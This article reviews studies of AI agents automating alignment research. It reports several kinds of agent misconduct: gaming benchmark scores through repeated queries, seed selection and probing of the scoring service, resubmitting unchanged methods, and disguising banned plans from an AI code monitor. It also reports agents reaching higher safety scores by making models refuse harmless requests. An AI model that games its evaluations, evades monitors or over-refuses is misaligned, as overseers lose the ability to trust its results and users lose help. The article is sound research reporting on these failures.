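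A trial on a production model was less successful. Wen and colleagues report applying the label-correcting method explained above, which scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data about which replies are more helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this as a trial of the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report no production trial of the method that scored 0.97.

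The trial seems to have failed because, as the 52% example suggests, the production model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues had asked it to choose between A and B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would produce stronger preferences. So far there is no evidence that the agents' methods work on a production model, though a single trial doesn't show that they can't.

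### How the agents exploited the score

Agents could ask for a score as often as they liked and build on whatever scored well. This turned the test set into a validation set, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. The 0.97 may therefore be partly luck or a close fit to those particular examples. Limiting requests helped only at an extreme limit of around ten in hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, agents rationed their requests and used the same tricks. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, because the agents had not searched for a good score on those tasks.

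Some of the tricks used patterns in the data. On the mathematics task, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents grouped solutions by which model had probably written them and learned which groups were more often correct. Other agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

Agents also took advantage of chance. Training is partly random, and the randomness depends on a number called the seed. In the most extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation of models. Other agents got information from the scoring service by changing individual predictions and watching whether the score went up.

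Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the set-up. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched one, agents found others.

Researchers learned nothing about supervision from some of the tricks that raised PGR. For example, a student that learns to choose the most common answer doesn't need a teacher. People will have to supervise work that they can't check by running a program, such as a plan for testing a future model's honesty. A method that depends on running programs would be useless for that work, even if its PGR were high.

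Wen and colleagues had tried to guard against this with a second test set of different or harder problems. It didn't help with the tricks on mathematics and code, because the same patterns appeared in the harder problems. The researchers recommend searching on several kinds of data at once, then testing the results on datasets not used in the search.

### Ten failures with existing benchmarks

Chen and colleagues followed much of that advice in their August study. They chose ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure. For each failure, they picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) with plenty of room to improve.

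For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. One round went as follows:

1. An agent reads the survey and the results so far, and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper explaining the method, before there are any results to explain away.
3. An AI monitor reads the code and rejects it if it breaks the rules.
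4. The agent trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program tests the trained model, and the agent posts the score for the others to see.

The rules banned benchmark data and answers written by Claude or any larger model. Otherwise an agent could have written thousands of good answers for the small model to copy, which would not help align a model more capable than Claude. Agents also had to submit a trained model instead of a list of predictions, so they could not work out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time.

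On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to the charts in the full report by Chen and colleagues.

| Alignment failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
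| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
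| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to the user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Why the score was a geometric mean

Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed. For three benchmarks, this is the cube root of the product of the three shares.

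Chen and colleagues scored each method by the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each benchmark, so that a trick that suits one benchmark scores little or nothing unless it also works on the rest. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 3% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 61% but a geometric mean of 29%. It would beat a method that closes 50% on each under the ordinary average, but lose to it under the geometric mean. If a method makes no improvement on one benchmark, it scores zero overall.

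They tested whether this was necessary by giving a team of agents only one prompt injection benchmark to improve on. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. Of two other benchmarks that measure the same failure, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9%.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks had a similar result. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark, and every team improved its score on that benchmark. But when Chen and colleagues tested each team's best method on the other benchmarks, the average change in score was close to zero.

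Combining benchmarks leaves an agent fewer ways to cheat, but the benchmarks can still share a weakness. The most obvious one on safety benchmarks is that a model can look safer by refusing more. In the jailbreak experiment, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. On one benchmark, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests, when the rules required at least 58%.

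### Hidden benchmarks and audits

Each failure had another benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues kept its data under a separate user account, which the agents' account had no permission to read. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

Some hidden benchmarks differed more than others from the ones the agents had worked on. The hallucination benchmark was an unrelated dataset on whether summaries match their sources. The power-seeking benchmark was an easier test because it used new games from a benchmark the agents had already been working on.

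For each failure, Chen and colleagues then selected the leading method with the best hidden score for two more tests. They applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, where it still worked. They also ran automated audits with Petri, an open-source tool, and models trained with the selected methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and length of conversation. Nobody had used the audits to choose the methods, so the audit results are the cleanest evidence in the study that the improvements were real.

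The audits also show that a benchmark score can exaggerate an improvement. An AI grader scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where 1 is safest. On prompt injection, training reduced the average from 8.7 to 2.1, about 86% of the way to a perfect 1. On deception, the selected method had closed 82% of the benchmark gap, but the average fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, about 28% of the way. Part of the difference between 82% and 28% may come from the harsh standard of grading each conversation by its worst moment.

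Most of the improvement in the audits came early. On deception, a mid-ranked method scored 5.4, no worse than the winner's 5.7. On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. This could be an early stage of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, where the proxy score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. But Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two failures, and say they cannot tell whether the gains had stopped or were only shrinking.

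### Side effects of the fixes

Making a model safer can make it less useful. Chen and colleagues checked for this with tests of general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any method that clearly lowered a score. Knowledge and mathematics scores mostly held up, but instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops passed the check because each test had only 200 to 300 questions, too few to reliably detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 points.

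The conflict with usefulness was clearer in two longer experiments, where agents worked on ten kinds of misconduct at once. Twelve agents spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model, and another twelve spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter one. This time the audits provided the score, and the average improved from 6.20 to 4.92 on the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 on the larger one. Fixing one kind of misconduct rarely made another much worse.

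The agents found much bigger improvements, but these came with more refusals. On the smaller model, the best accepted method had an overall safety score of 21.6, and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 rejected methods, 69 made the model refuse too often. On the larger model, the winning method passed the refusal check by a thousandth of a point. A search with hundreds of attempts tends to find methods that only just satisfy the rules, so it matters a great deal exactly where people set each limit.

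### Attempts to cheat

After each run, AI monitors read the agents' full records, including their reasoning. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor that approved the code. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating.

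Only one cheating entry reached the top three for its failure, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None of the cheating entries became a method that the study reports.

The agents in April had cheated in more inventive ways, but the studies can't be compared directly because many of the earlier tricks were impossible in August. The monitors also depended on agents revealing their intentions. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitors caught most of the cheating, since Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of later models. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that optimised harder for its score might tamper with the scoring or report only its best runs.

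### A comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods under the same rules. The participants had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The research team then implemented and tested the ideas.

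The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. For jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. For sycophancy, the figures were 26% and 12%. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

However, the researchers had to write down a complete method without seeing how any version of it performed, while the agents tried something, looked at the score and tried again, about 150 times. For power seeking, the agents competed against a single human idea.

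Choosing the best of many attempts also favours lucky measurements. If every method really closed 50% of the gap and measurement error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of 150 methods would appear to close about 63%, and the best of six about 56%. This much luck could not explain the difference on jailbreaks, but the chance to learn from results might explain most of it. Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. Anthropic's summary reports that agents closed 85% of the deception gap and people 20%, but this compares the average of the agents' best methods with the average of all six human ideas. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' figure.

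The best human idea for reducing deception was very similar to the agents' best one. Both first ask the model a question without pressure, to find out what it believes. They then ask again with some pressure to lie, such as the promise of a tip, and train the model to give its original answer. The agents' version adds pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. The model has to correct the false statement and accept the true one, so it can't succeed by contradicting everything.

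The agents mostly refined published ideas. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered surprising, the audit results were much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

Starting from a human idea made no clear difference either, as thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers on such problems. But every run began with a survey of research by people, so the experiment shows only that an additional human idea didn't help. Giving five agents five different ideas didn't help either, which seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a lot. The studies differ in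 too many ways to say why their results differ.

### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In the experiments so far, a very capable model was fixing small ones. Developers who want AI to align its successors need a weaker model to align a stronger one, so Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through little of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The Opus version was only slightly stronger, scoring 158 to Sonnet 5's 156 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

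Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all its training, had closed 72%. The best dataset contained about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets.

That is an impressive result for so little data, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Sonnet 5 optimized the audit score directly and kept the best of its attempts, while Anthropic's usual training also has to address failures that the audit left out, such as political bias. Chen and colleagues did reject data that made the model more aware of being tested, which rules out one easy way to improve an audit score. They did not check whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, and a production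 model would go through a lot of this training.

### What a benchmark can settle

Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly in response to Bowkis and colleagues, who had warned that people would miss the errors in automated alignment research. They consider their approach comparatively safe because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". A revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), is more careful. It refers to benchmarks that people specify in advance, "rather than open-ended human judgment", and drops the word "reliably" from the title.

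The change is sensible because people still made many of the judgements. They chose the ten failures, decided how many refusals were too many, and approved each benchmark after reading about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. They did this before the search began, so the agents could not persuade anyone to make a more favourable decision afterwards. But if a benchmark measured the wrong thing, every method that scored well on it would have the same fault.

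Bowkis and colleagues' argument is mainly about what the results imply for a more capable model, and no benchmark in the study can settle that. The deception benchmarks, for example, test whether a small model will contradict a fact it knows because a user offers it a tip. Developers of a far more capable model would worry about other kinds of lie, such as the model hiding a flaw in a month of research because it expects nobody to find it. Training a model not to lie for a tip might do nothing to prevent that. The tests on larger models help somewhat, but they measured the same kinds of behaviour, and the largest model in the main experiments had 14 billion parameters.

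Both sides can be right, because the benchmarks and audits give good evidence that the agents reduced the failures they were working on, but much less evidence about failures that appear only in more capable models. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

They describe two further problems that would get worse as models improve. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark, so agents have no score to raise. Others may appear only after a model has worked for days. An agent can try hundreds of ideas if each test takes 30 minutes, but very few if each takes a week. Alignment research would then slow down, while capabilities research might still get quick feedback.

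One of their proposals to address the question of relevance is to use past generations of AI systems to train a model that predicts which failures will appear in the next one. This would make part of the disputed judgement measurable, as long as future models keep failing in ways similar to past models.

### Attempts elsewhere

Anthropic has released the code for both studies, but no other group appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026. The closest work by other groups tests parts of the same idea.

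*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a narrower search, which used AlphaEvolve to design probes for Google's Gemini. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and the aim was to find designs that still work on unfamiliar inputs. AlphaEvolve also searched for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Both problems suit the loop well because a program can score a probe by its accuracy and a prompt by whether it succeeds.

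*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents can train language models without human help. It tests general ability, and its impact statement points out that this skill could speed up both useful research and dangerous applications. Chen and colleagues cite it, along with the April study, as evidence that agents doing this kind of work are prone to cheating.

The most recent result is less favourable to automation. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), published in late October, studied agents that were asked to create new benchmarks, and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. Human ideas had made no difference in August, but the task then was different. People had already chosen the benchmarks, and the agents only had to find methods that scored well on them. Human judgement may still help most in deciding what to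 measure, which is also the part of the work that the critics worry about.

*Aligning Autoresearch* also introduces HackBench, which tests whether agents can locate metric gaming in a piece of research. Current agents did not do this well enough. The 2.4% cheating rate in the August study counts only the cheating that Claude models found, so this result is a reason to treat that rate as a minimum.
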